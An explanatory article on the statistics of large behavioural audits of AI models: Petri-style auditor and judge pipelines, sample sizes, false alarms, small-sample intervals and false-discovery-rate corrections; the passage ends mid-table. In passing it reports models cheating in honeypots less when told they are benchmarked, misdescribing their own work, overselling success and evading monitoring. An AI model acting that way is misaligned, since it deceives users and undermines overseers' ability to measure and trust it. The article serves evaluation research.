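# Statistical Inference in Large Behavioural Audits of AI Models

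## What does a large behavioural audit measure, and why are there so few samples of each behaviour?

A behavioural audit tests what an AI model tends to do. Auditors put the model into hundreds or thousands of situations, record how it acts, and estimate how often it lies to a user, exceeds its permissions or does something else on their list. Developers run these audits before they release a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that safety evaluations help it decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards should ship with it.

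Anthropic says in the guide that a safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause harm, as opposed to specific capabilities. One clear success may be enough to show that a model can do something, but auditors need repeated trials to estimate how often it does it. Large audits run many trials in total but very few for each behaviour. With ten conversations per behaviour, chance alone will make some harmless behaviours look alarming and hide some real problems.

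### From scenario to score

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri (the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source program for running such audits. A run begins with a scenario (a "seed instruction" in Petri's terminology), which is a short text in ordinary language that describes what to probe. In one group of scenarios, the model under test works as an agent inside a fictional company. It has a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and evidence of the company's wrongdoing is buried in the files. The researchers want to see whether the model leaks this evidence.

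The scenario goes to an auditor, an AI model that plays every part except that of the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployed model works under), speaks as the user, and invents software tools and their outputs. It can also rewind the conversation to try another approach, or write part of the target's replies itself. A judge, usually a third AI model, then reads the record of all this, called the transcript, and scores it on a list of dimensions, which are broad kinds of conduct such as deception or sycophancy. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the worst ones themselves.

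The first version of Petri came with 111 scenarios, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more, for a total of 181. Each target model went through every scenario twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from three companies scored each transcript once, giving 1,086 scores. A sample is one run of the model, so three scores of the same transcript still count as one sample, and 1,086 is the wrong sample size. Extra judges help with scoring errors, but they don't add observations of the target's behaviour.

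Anthropic's internal audits follow the same basic design on a larger scale. Anthropic reports them in system cards, the long reports that developers publish about new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes 2,300 sessions drawn from about 1,150 scenarios. Two auditor models each ran every scenario once. The judge scored "several dozen" dimensions, and the card lists 41. By September the audit had nearly doubled in size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives about 4,100 sessions and 2,100 scenarios. Version 5.2 followed in November, and its card again has a section on the automated audit, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

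### Well-sampled averages, thinly sampled behaviours

In the Mythos 5.1 audit, the judge scored every transcript on every dimension, except in a few cases where a dimension could not apply. Even a conversation about personal finances was scored for political propaganda and harmful sexual content. As a result, each dimension's average covers about 4,100 transcripts. Suppose, for simplicity, that each score is a yes or no and that 5% of transcripts are a yes. The usual 95% margin of error is then about 0.7 percentage points, though the true margin is a little wider because runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other. With Petri 2.0's 362 transcripts, the margin is about 2.2 points. Either sample is large enough to distinguish a model that deceives users in 5% of transcripts from one that does so in 15%.

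A single scenario gets two runs, so the only rates an auditor can observe for it are 0%, 50% and 100%. If the model misbehaves in that scenario one time in five, there is a 64% chance that it won't misbehave in either run.

Most of what an auditor would want to know is closer to the result of a single scenario than to the average over all of them. A behaviour is something a model may or may not do in a stated kind of situation, defined precisely enough to score. One example, within the dimension of "deception", is deleting a failing test and then reporting that the whole test suite has been converted. A developer can act on a finding that specific, but only a handful of scenarios give a model any chance to behave this way. If five do, at two runs each, the audit contains ten relevant samples, and the other four thousand transcripts have no bearing on the behaviour.

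Averaging over all scenarios also makes the score hard to interpret. If only 10 of Petri's 181 scenarios can elicit a behaviour, a model that always shows it in such scenarios averages 10/181, or 5.5%. Adding ten more scenarios of the same type would raise the average to 10.5% without any change in the model. Anthropic says of both Petri 2.0 and its internal audit that absolute scores depend on the share of scenarios that could plausibly elicit the conduct. It calls that share "largely arbitrary" and says the scores are therefore mainly useful for comparing models that went through the same scenarios.

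### Why auditors do not simply run more

Cost is the most obvious limit on the number of samples, especially for long agent tasks. A coding agent rereads its growing history at every step, so its input adds up quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. If the target reads two million tokens in a session and writes 100,000, the session costs $20 at list price, excluding the auditor and the judge. At that rate, 20,000 sessions cost $400,000, and 200,000 cost $4 million. Short chats cost far less, and a developer running its own model does not pay list price, but testing still takes up machines it could use for other work. Expense limits outside researchers most. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher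 peralice wanted to know how changes to a prompt affect cheating but tested only the most informative change, because such measurements are expensive.

Someone then has to read the transcripts. For the whole alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, which included the audit, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of targeted transcripts, and its experts reviewed hundreds by hand, roughly one in a hundred. Together with the rest of the work, this took many person-days. Reading quickly is also risky. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, they looked like false positives. A closer reading showed that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

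Scenarios also take labour to write. Anthropic's internal list is largely handwritten, and the Petri team describes drafting each scenario, trying it on a few models, reading the output and revising the scenario.

Budget is only part of the reason. Between April and September, Anthropic raised the number of sessions from 2,300 to 4,100, but it used the extra sessions for new scenarios rather than more runs of old ones, so the number of runs per scenario stayed at about two. This is reasonable if the main worry is a problem nobody thought to test for, because a new scenario may reveal one, while a third run of an old scenario mostly makes an existing estimate more precise. So far, then, larger audits have covered more behaviours with hardly any more samples of each.

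Some behaviours are too rare for any realistic budget to be enough. Anthropic ran 24 hours of alignment testing, including a scaled-up automated audit, before letting its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview as an agent. The testing missed the most concerning behaviours, which were found only in monitored use afterwards. Anthropic says this was partly because auditor models struggle to fake very long transcripts, and partly because many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need a great many transcripts to spot them. In the later card, Anthropic says that no feasible number of investigations could characterise some behaviours well, and it regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

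### A propensity belongs to a set of situations

Auditors can collect more samples of a rare behaviour by building situations designed to elicit it, but the rate they measure then applies only to those situations.

The propensity of a model for a behaviour is the probability that it shows the behaviour in one run drawn from a stated distribution of situations. Chance enters twice, since the situation varies and the same model can also act differently in the same situation from one run to the next. Write p(s) for the chance that the model shows the behaviour in one run of situation s, and w(s) for the share of runs that start from s. Then

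propensity = Σ w(s) × p(s),

an average over situations, weighted by how often each one comes up. The model determines the p(s). The auditors determine the w(s) when they write their scenarios.

peralice's experiment shows how much this matters. In a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the model was told, in one line added at the start of the prompt, that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. An audit with the line in half of its runs would report about 20%, and one with the line in a tenth of them about 31%. All of these figures are correct, but they are propensities over different distributions of prompts. The line made little difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it), so the comparison between the two models also depends on which prompt the auditor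 picks. peralice describes the work as a couple of days' research and very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

Subtler changes also have effects. In the whistleblowing scenarios, Anthropic removed one element at a time and scored seven models again. With the original text, scores ranged from about 0.25 for GPT-5 to about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the instruction to act independently brought every model to or near its lowest score, and GPT-5 fell below 0.05. When the Petri team later rewrote scenarios to make them more realistic, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic thinks this happened because some models missed the temptations, which now came later and were surrounded by mundane material.

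The rate of a behaviour in an audit can be higher or lower than its rate in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's agent safety evaluations with the same models in comparable production situations. All six did worse in the evaluations, contrary to the common worry that a model will notice a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Telling an agent only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for, whether accurately or not, changed the results a good deal. This need not conflict with peralice's result, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

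*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports rates from real use. In 8,600 sessions with coding agents, it found severe overselling of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in also about 2%. Users supplied the situations, so these rates describe those users' traffic. An audit full of scenarios that tempt agents to misbehave could easily find a rate ten times as high for the same agents without contradicting these results.

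### The example audit

Statistical methods are hard to compare on real audits because nobody knows the true propensities. An invented audit avoids this problem. It covers 2,000 behaviours with 10 samples each, or 20,000 samples in all. Of these behaviours, 1,900 are benign, with a propensity of 1%, and 100 are concerning, with a propensity of 20%. A real auditor would see only the 2,000 counts, each between 0 and 10, and would have to guess which kind of behaviour produced each one.

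The example's size is realistic. Twenty thousand samples is in the range of what Anthropic generated for the whole Mythos 5.1 assessment, and a behaviour gets ten samples when five scenarios can bring it out and each runs twice. Using only two propensities is unrealistic, since real ones would spread over the whole range from almost never to almost always. The example also starts with two overly optimistic assumptions, that the judge never errs and that the samples are independent of one another.

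Whether a 1% rate is benign is a judgement that can't be made by statistics alone. A model that flatters its user in one conversation out of a hundred is a nuisance at worst, but one that sabotages its user's work that often is unusable. Zhang calls 2% a small but non-negligible fraction, which seems right for severe misconduct. A real audit would need different benign rates for different behaviours, but the example uses a single rate to keep the arithmetic short.

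### Two ways to be wrong about one behaviour

For each behaviour on the list, the judge scores ten samples, and each sample that shows the behaviour is a hit. The auditor must then decide whether to flag the behaviour, meaning to report it as concerning.

The standard approach starts from a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the data would have to overturn. Here, the null hypothesis is that the propensity is no higher than the harmless level of 1%. The auditor then calculates the p-value, which is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the propensity is exactly 1%, the chance of no hits in ten samples is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. The p-value of a single hit is the chance of getting at least one, which is the remaining 9.6%. Two hits have a p-value of about 0.4%, so they are much harder to attribute to chance.

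A p-value of 0.4% means that a harmless behaviour would produce two or more hits 0.4% of the time. People often misread it as a 0.4% chance that the behaviour is harmless. That probability also depends on how many harmless behaviours are on the list, which the p-value calculation doesn't include.

Flagging a benign behaviour is a false alarm (a type I error), and failing to flag a concerning one is a miss (a type II error). Power is the probability that the auditor flags a concerning behaviour, which is one minus the probability of a miss.

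With only ten samples, the auditor can lower the risk of a false alarm only by raising the risk of a miss, and vice versa. Suppose the auditor flags any behaviour with two or more hits. A benign behaviour then sets off a false alarm 0.4% of the time, but the rule catches a behaviour with a propensity of 20% only 62% of the time. The next lower threshold is a single hit, which raises the power to 89% but also raises the risk of a false alarm to 9.6%.

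## How many false alarms and missed behaviours should an audit expect?

If an auditor flags every behaviour with at least two hits, each benign behaviour has a 0.4% chance of causing a false alarm. The example audit includes 1,900 benign behaviours, so the auditor should expect about eight false alarms. Under any flagging rule, the expected number of false alarms or missed behaviours is the chance of that error for one behaviour multiplied by the number of behaviours that could produce it.

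### Three flagging rules on the example audit

The number of hits in n independent samples follows the binomial distribution. For a behaviour with propensity p,

P(k hits) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n samples are the hits. For a benign behaviour, n is 10 and p is 0.01:

- no hits: 0.99^10 = 90.4%
- one hit: 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 = 9.1%
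- two hits: 45 × 0.01² × 0.99^8 = 0.42%
- three or more: the remaining 0.01%

With p = 0.2, the same steps give 10.7%, 26.8%, 30.2% and 32.2% for a concerning behaviour. Multiplying the first set of percentages by 1,900 and this second set by 100 gives the average counts for an audit.

| Hits in 10 samples | Benign behaviours | Concerning behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,718 | 11 |
| 1 | 174 | 27 |
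| 2 | 8 | 30 |
| 3 or more | 0.2 | 32 |

The auditor sees only each row's total. About 200 behaviours have exactly one hit, and the auditor cannot tell from the counts which 27 of them are concerning.

A flagging rule sets a minimum number of hits, and the auditor reports every behaviour in this table that reaches it. If the minimum is one hit, there are 174 + 8 + 0.2, or about 182, false flags and 27 + 30 + 32, or 89, true flags. The auditor would report 271 behaviours, of which 182, or 67%, would be harmless.

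| Flag at | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are false | Concerning behaviours missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hit or more | 182 | 89 | 67% | 11 |
| 2 hits or more | 8 | 62 | 11% | 38 |
| 3 hits or more | 0.2 | 32 | 0.7% | 68 |

These are averages, and a single audit will differ from them. Under the two-hit rule, the number of false flags would nearly always fall between 3 and 14.

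Raising the threshold from one hit to two removes 174 false flags and loses 27 true ones, which is worthwhile for almost any purpose. Raising it from two to three removes only 8 more false flags and loses another 30 true ones, which makes sense only if a false report would have serious consequences, such as delaying a release.

Reading the transcripts more closely does not help with these false flags. The judge in the example never errs, so the model did flatter the user in every conversation counted as a hit. The mistake is concluding from one or two hits that the model does it often, and only further runs can correct that. The problem also arises in practice. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when language models searched for behaviour patterns without statistical safeguards, 40% to 95% of the patterns they found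 were false.

### Why the share of false flags depends on the base rate

The base rate is the share of behaviours on the list that are concerning. In the example it is 100 out of 2,000, or 5%. If it were 10 out of 2,000 and everything else stayed the same, the two-hit rule would produce 8.5 false flags (1,990 × 0.43%) and 6.2 true ones (10 × 62%). The share of flags that are false would rise from 11% to 58%, even though each benign behaviour is as likely to cause a false alarm as before.

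Writing the result as a ratio shows why:

false flags / true flags = (benign / concerning) × (false-alarm rate / power).

The ratio of false flags to true ones is the number of benign behaviours per concerning one, multiplied by the rule's false-alarm rate divided by its detection rate. The first factor rises from 19 to 199 when concerning behaviours become ten times rarer. The second depends on the rule. For the two-hit rule it is 0.43% / 62%, or about 1/146, so half of the flags are false when there are 146 benign behaviours for each concerning one. For the one-hit rule, half are false at a ratio of only about 9 to 1. When the list has only 10 concerning behaviours, 96% of the one-hit rule's flags are false. The three-hit rule reduces that share to 7%, but it finds only 3 of the 10.

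If a developer fixed 90 of the 100 concerning behaviours and repeated the audit with the same rule, the model would be much safer, but a much larger share of the flags would be false alarms. If the developer fixed all 100, the audit would still flag eight or nine behaviours, all of them harmless.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a test of this last case. The researchers tested a method for finding features of test questions that are associated with more model errors. They repeatedly shuffled the errors at random among the questions, which destroyed any real pattern, and ran the method on each shuffle. On one benchmark, the method's first stage still reported at least one pattern in 22.6% of the shuffles at one setting and in 9.8% at a stricter one.

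An auditor doesn't know the base rate before the audit and, with so few samples, may not know it well afterwards, so it is sensible to calculate the result for several values. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial filter for harmful text, reports precision, the share of flags that are correct, at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It does this because precision on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts is a poor guide to the precision a moderator would see when harm is rare. For the two-hit rule in the example audit, the same three base rates give false shares of 40%, 11% and 6%.

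### Which behaviours an audit misses

The number of misses depends on how often the concerning behaviours occur, and the example simplifies this by giving all of them a propensity of 20%. Under the two-hit rule, ten samples catch a behaviour with a propensity of 50% in 99% of audits, but this falls to 62% at a propensity of 20%, 26% at 10% and 9% at 5%. An audit of this size therefore misses most behaviours that a model shows only occasionally.

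In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured how many failures go undetected when each prompt is sampled only a few times. They gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, 5 times each in one run and 150 times each in a separate run. The overall rate of unsafe responses was nearly the same in both, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe responses in the shorter run, 790 produced at least one in the longer run.

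Both results follow from the sample sizes. The average pools every response, so five samples per prompt already give it more than 28,000 observations. A prompt that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)^N chance of showing no failures in N samples, which is 77% for p = 5% and N = 5. The 790 prompts should not all count as concerning. A prompt that fails once in 150 runs may well have a failure rate below 1%, and some recorded failures may be mistakes by the automated judge, which agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses.

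Advice on how many samples to take can vary widely because people are asking different questions. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three samples per prompt. In its data for Llama 3.1 8B, one sample matched the majority verdict of 20 samples 92.5% of the time, and three samples matched it 95% of the time. A majority verdict only shows whether the model misbehaves more than half the time. A prompt that draws a harmful answer in 20% of runs counts as safe by that standard, and three samples would include no harmful answer about half the time.

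Taking more samples of each behaviour reduces both false alarms and missed behaviours, which changing the threshold cannot do. With 30 samples of each and a threshold of three hits, the example audit would produce about 6 false flags and 96 true ones, but it would need 60,000 samples instead of 20,000.

Comparing two models on a rare behaviour takes even more prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a new model that cuts a harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting that improvement with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm takes about 3,679 prompts per model. All eight safety benchmarks in the analysis fall short of 80%, with power ranging from 15% to 59%.

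### What one estimate from ten samples is worth

Audits often report a rate for each behaviour as well as a flag. With ten samples, the observed rate can only be a multiple of 10%, so a benign behaviour with a true rate of 1% will have an observed rate of either 0% or at least ten times the true rate.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. A method for 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true propensity in 95% of repetitions of the whole experiment. The percentage that it achieves in fact is its coverage. The most familiar method rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. If p̂ is the observed rate, the interval, also known as the Wald interval, is

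p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For two hits in ten, this gives 20% ± 25 percentage points, or −5% to 45%, but a propensity can't be negative. The result is worse for no hits, because the term under the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. That implies the model never does it, which ten samples can't prove.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data, so that they would know the true rates. They drew 100 true success rates at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 yes-or-no results), or 80,000 datasets in total, and they repeated the procedure with five random seeds. For each dataset, they calculated intervals by several methods at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how many contained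 the true rate.

The 95% CLT intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time at every sample size, and the shortfall was largest for small samples. Even with 100 samples, ten times as many as in the example audit, they contained it only 92.5% of the time. Other methods achieved the same coverage with narrower intervals. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets at random from the observed one, also performed badly. If an audit finds no hits in ten samples, every dataset drawn from them is also ten zeros, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

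A behavioural audit is harder than this simulation because most of its propensities are close to zero. In the example, a concerning behaviour has a propensity of 20%, and by the binomial formula the CLT interval from ten samples contains the true value 89% of the time. For a benign behaviour, with a propensity of 1%, it does so less than 10% of the time, because about 90% of the time there are no hits and the interval contains only zero.

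In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found the same weakness in simulations with twelve true rates between 2% and 98%. With 15 samples, nominal 95% intervals from both the CLT and the bootstrap covered the true rate 69% of the time. In the worst setting, the CLT interval covered it 17% of the time. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 samples, and every behaviour in the example audit has fewer than 15.

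### Better intervals for small samples

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The first is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The CLT method calculates the margin of error from the observed rate, which is why the margin vanishes when that rate is zero. Wilson's method instead goes through the possible true rates θ and keeps each one that could plausibly have produced the data, with the margin calculated from θ itself:

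|p̂ − θ| ≤ z × √(θ(1 − θ)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For two hits in ten, z²/n is 0.384. The centre is (0.2 + 0.192)/1.384, or 28.3%, and the margin is 0.314/1.384, or 22.7 points, so the interval runs from about 6% to 51%. Two hits in ten are therefore compatible with a behaviour the model shows only occasionally and with one it shows about half the time.

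The second replacement is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the auditor believes about the propensity before seeing any data, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which every propensity from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After k hits in n samples, the updated distribution has a simple form:

θ ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k).

The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this Beta distribution. For two hits in ten, the distribution is Beta(3, 9) and the interval is 6% to 52%, almost the same as Wilson's. Unlike with Wilson's, if the prior is right, this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the propensity. People often wrongly interpret ordinary confidence intervals this way.

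A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees a coverage of at least 95%, at the price of wider intervals.

| Hits in 10 | CLT | Wilson | Beta-Bernoulli, uniform prior | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0.2% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | −9% to 29% | 1.8% to 40% | 2.3% to 41% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 2 | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% | 6% to 52% | 2.5% to 56% |
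| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% | 7% to 65% |

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every sample size. Arawjo also recommends Wilson intervals for yes-or-no data and measured 96% coverage with 15 samples. Even these intervals are wide, and they narrow slowly as the sample grows. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when chatbots step in to protect a user, reports Wilson intervals for 30 scored runs per condition. With 30 runs, an observed rate of 10% has an interval from 3.5% to 25.6%.

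The Wilson interval's coverage is good on average across propensities, but it can drop below 95% at particular ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found a low of 89%, with 11 samples and a true rate of 95%. By symmetry, the same holds for a true rate of 5%. Coverage is also low for the benign behaviours in the example, at 90.4%, because a single hit puts the lower end of the interval at 1.8%, above their true rate of 1%.

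This matters if an auditor uses the intervals to decide what to flag. One possible rule is to flag a behaviour when its whole 95% interval lies above 1%. With Wilson intervals, this is the same as flagging at one hit and produces the same 182 false flags. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, it amounts to the two-hit rule. Bowyer and colleagues regard Clopper–Pearson as too conservative for estimating a rate, which is fair, but the extra caution is useful for this decision. Neither interval accounts for the number of behaviours on the list, as formal multiple-comparison corrections do.

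These formulas all assume independent samples, so they understate the uncertainty when runs share a prompt. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that allowed for shared prompts and games were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals. Ten samples from five scenarios run twice each may therefore give less information than ten independent samples.

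The prior is a further difficulty with the Bayesian interval. With a uniform prior, the average estimate after k hits in n samples is (1 + k)/(2 + n), so a behaviour with no hits in ten samples gets an estimate of 1/12, or 8.3%, which is eight times too high for a benign behaviour. Bowyer and colleagues tested mismatched priors by drawing the true rates from narrower distributions, including one centred near 17%, while still assuming a uniform one. With few samples the Bayesian intervals were too wide, but their coverage was generally at least as good as that of the CLT intervals, and the problem faded with more data.

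None of those distributions resembles a list on which 95% of the propensities are 1%, and ten samples per behaviour are too few for the problem to fade. About 1,729 of the 2,000 behaviours in the example show no hits, which is strong evidence that high propensities are rare on this list, but an interval calculated from one behaviour's ten samples does not use that evidence.

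## How do multiple-comparison corrections work on counts this small?

Multiple-comparison corrections allow for the length of the list by demanding stronger evidence for each flag as the number of tests grows.

Under the 1% null, the p-value is 0.096 for one hit, 0.0043 for two, 0.00011 for three and 0.000002 for four. An auditor who tested each behaviour at the usual 5% level, without correcting for the number of behaviours, would therefore flag any behaviour with two or more hits.

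### Avoiding even one false flag

The strictest corrections control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false flag in the whole audit. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate α by the number of tests m and flags only behaviours with

p ≤ α/m.

Each benign behaviour then has at most an α/m chance of causing a false alarm. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false alarm across m benign behaviours is at most α. This holds even if the behaviours aren't independent.

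In the example audit, the corrected threshold is 5% divided by 2,000, or 0.000025. A behaviour needs at least four hits to meet it. A concerning behaviour produces that many 12% of the time, so the auditor finds about 12 of the 100 concerning behaviours. There is roughly one false flag in every 260 audits.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee with slightly looser thresholds:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
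2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the one after that with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and flag every behaviour before it.

To see why this is safe, suppose m₀ of the behaviours are benign. When the procedure reaches the first benign one, at least m₀ behaviours remain, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance that any of the m₀ benign behaviours has a p-value that low is at most α.

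Holm's method always flags at least as many behaviours as Bonferroni's, but in the example both flag the same 12. Holm's threshold rises with each flag, but after 12 flags it has risen only from 0.05/2,000 to 0.05/1,988. The method would flag behaviours with three hits only after it had flagged more than 1,500 others.

### Limiting the share of false flags

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that many problems do not require avoiding every error. They proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flags that are false, counting the share as zero when nothing is flagged. If audits with no flags were left out instead, no method could guarantee a low rate, because when every behaviour is benign, any flag makes the false share 100%.

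Their procedure, known as BH, has three steps:

1. Choose the highest acceptable FDR, q, and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest position k at which the k-th p-value is no more than k × q/m.
3. Flag the behaviours in positions 1 to k.

Benjamini and Hochberg demonstrated their procedure (BH) on 15 comparisons from a trial of two treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. The five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. Bonferroni's threshold at 5% is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, which three of them meet. BH's threshold at 5% for the fourth is 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.013, so that result is also significant under BH. The fourth comparison was the one for deaths, so the claim that the new treatment saved lives was supported under BH but not under Bonferroni.

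The idea behind BH is to estimate the share of false flags at every possible threshold. A benign behaviour has a p-value of t or less with a probability of at most t, so an audit of m behaviours should expect at most m × t false flags at that threshold. The auditor can count the actual flags. Dividing the first number by the second gives a cautious estimate of the false share, and BH picks the loosest threshold at which this estimate is no higher than q. For an average run of the example audit, the estimates are:

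| Flag at | p-value | False flags if all 2,000 were benign | Actual flags | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hit or more | 0.096 | 191 | 271 | 71% |
| 2 hits or more | 0.0043 | 8.5 | 70.5 | 12% |
| 3 hits or more | 0.00011 | 0.23 | 32.4 | 0.7% |
| 4 hits or more | 0.000002 | 0.004 | 12.1 | 0.03% |

With q at 10%, BH requires three hits. It finds 32 of the 100 concerning behaviours, nearly three times as many as Bonferroni, and raises a false flag in about one audit in five.

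Choosing a threshold after seeing the data could bias the estimate, so the guarantee needs a proof. For independent tests there is a short one. Take a single benign behaviour and hold all the other p-values fixed. They determine how many flags there will be in total if BH flags this behaviour too. Call that number k. BH flags the behaviour if its p-value is at most k × q/m, which has a probability of at most k × q/m. One false flag among k adds 1/k to the false share, so on average this behaviour adds at most (k × q/m) × (1/k), or q/m. Adding up the m₀ benign behaviours gives

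FDR ≤ (m₀/m) × q,

which is 9.5% in the example.

BH becomes stricter as the model improves, whereas a fixed rule stays the same. If a developer fixed all 100 concerning behaviours, BH would flag nothing in more than 99% of audits.

### Why the audit achieves 1% when it allows 10%

The proven upper bound on the FDR is 9.5%, but the true FDR in the example is about 0.7%. The gap arises because ten samples can produce only eleven different p-values, none of them between 0.00011 and 0.0043. With 32 flags, the BH cutoff is 32 × 0.1/2,000, or 0.0016. If p-values could take any value, a benign behaviour would be flagged with probability 0.0016. In fact it needs at least three hits to be flagged, which is about fourteen times less likely.

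Raising q has no effect over a wide range, then sharply increases the number of flags. At 10%, behaviours with two hits qualify only if at least 86 behaviours have two hits or more, and the average audit has about 70. Any q between roughly 0.7% and 12% leads to the same rule in an average audit, which is to flag only behaviours with at least three hits. At 15%, the requirement drops to 57, which nearly every audit meets. Moving from 10% to 15% raises the number of concerning behaviours correctly flagged from 32 to 62, but 15% also produces 8 false flags. Auditors benefit from working out which p-values are possible before choosing q.

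Statisticians have tried several ways to recover this lost power. The simplest is the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. For two hits it is 0.0022 instead of 0.0043, which is low enough for BH at 10% to flag at two hits. But the two-hit rule has a true FDR of 11%, which exceeds the audit's limit. As Meah and Döhler (2023) point out in *Improved null proportion estimators for multiple discrete tests with plug-in FDR control*, mid-p-values are shifted towards zero, and the usual guarantee depends on p-values that are not too small. An overshoot of one or two percentage points may be acceptable, but 10% is then only a target.

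Other methods use the exact set of p-values that each test can produce. BH treats every benign behaviour as having a chance t of getting a p-value of t or lower. Heyse's 2011 version replaces t with the average of the behaviours' true chances. Suppose the example audit added 2,000 more behaviours with a single sample each. One sample gives a p-value of either 1 or 0.01, so none of the new behaviours could reach 0.0043. BH would still raise the number of two-hit behaviours it requires from 86 to 171, because the list is twice as long, while Heyse's method would leave it at 86.

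Heyse's method does not always keep the FDR below q. *Improving the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure for Discrete Tests* (Döhler, Durand and Roquain, 2017) introduced slightly stricter versions and proved that they keep the FDR below q when the tests are independent. On a dataset about drug side effects, Heyse's thresholds were about three times as large as BH's, and the stricter versions' thresholds were close to Heyse's.

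None of this helps the original example audit, where every behaviour has ten samples and a 1% null. All the tests then share the same possible p-values, and Döhler and colleagues prove that in this case Heyse's method flags exactly what BH flags. They consider this an extreme case that rarely occurs in practice. Real audits, whose sample sizes and harmless rates vary across behaviours, have more to gain.

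A further improvement starts from the factor m₀/m in the guarantee. If an auditor knew that only half of the behaviours were benign, BH could use twice the q and still keep its promise. Storey's method estimates the number of benign behaviours from the large p-values, which come mostly from benign ones:

m₀ ≈ (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (1 − λ),

where λ is a cut-off such as 0.5. The formula assumes that benign p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that half of them lie above 0.5. In the example, 90% of them do, because a behaviour with no hits has a p-value of 1. About 1,729 behaviours have no hits, and the formula estimates that 3,460 of the 2,000 behaviours are benign. Meah and Döhler found the same fault in simulations of 500 discrete tests, where the median estimate of the benign share was 1.6 and the truth was 1. Their remedy is to divide by the actual probability that a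 benign p-value exceeds λ. Here that is 0.904, and the estimate becomes 1,913, very close to the true 1,900.

A better estimate of the share of benign behaviours hardly matters for this audit, where that share is 95%. Even the exact figure lowers the requirement for two-hit behaviours only from 86 to 82, still well above the usual 70.

More samples help far more than a cleverer correction, as the last row of this table shows.

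| Rule | Hits needed | True flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
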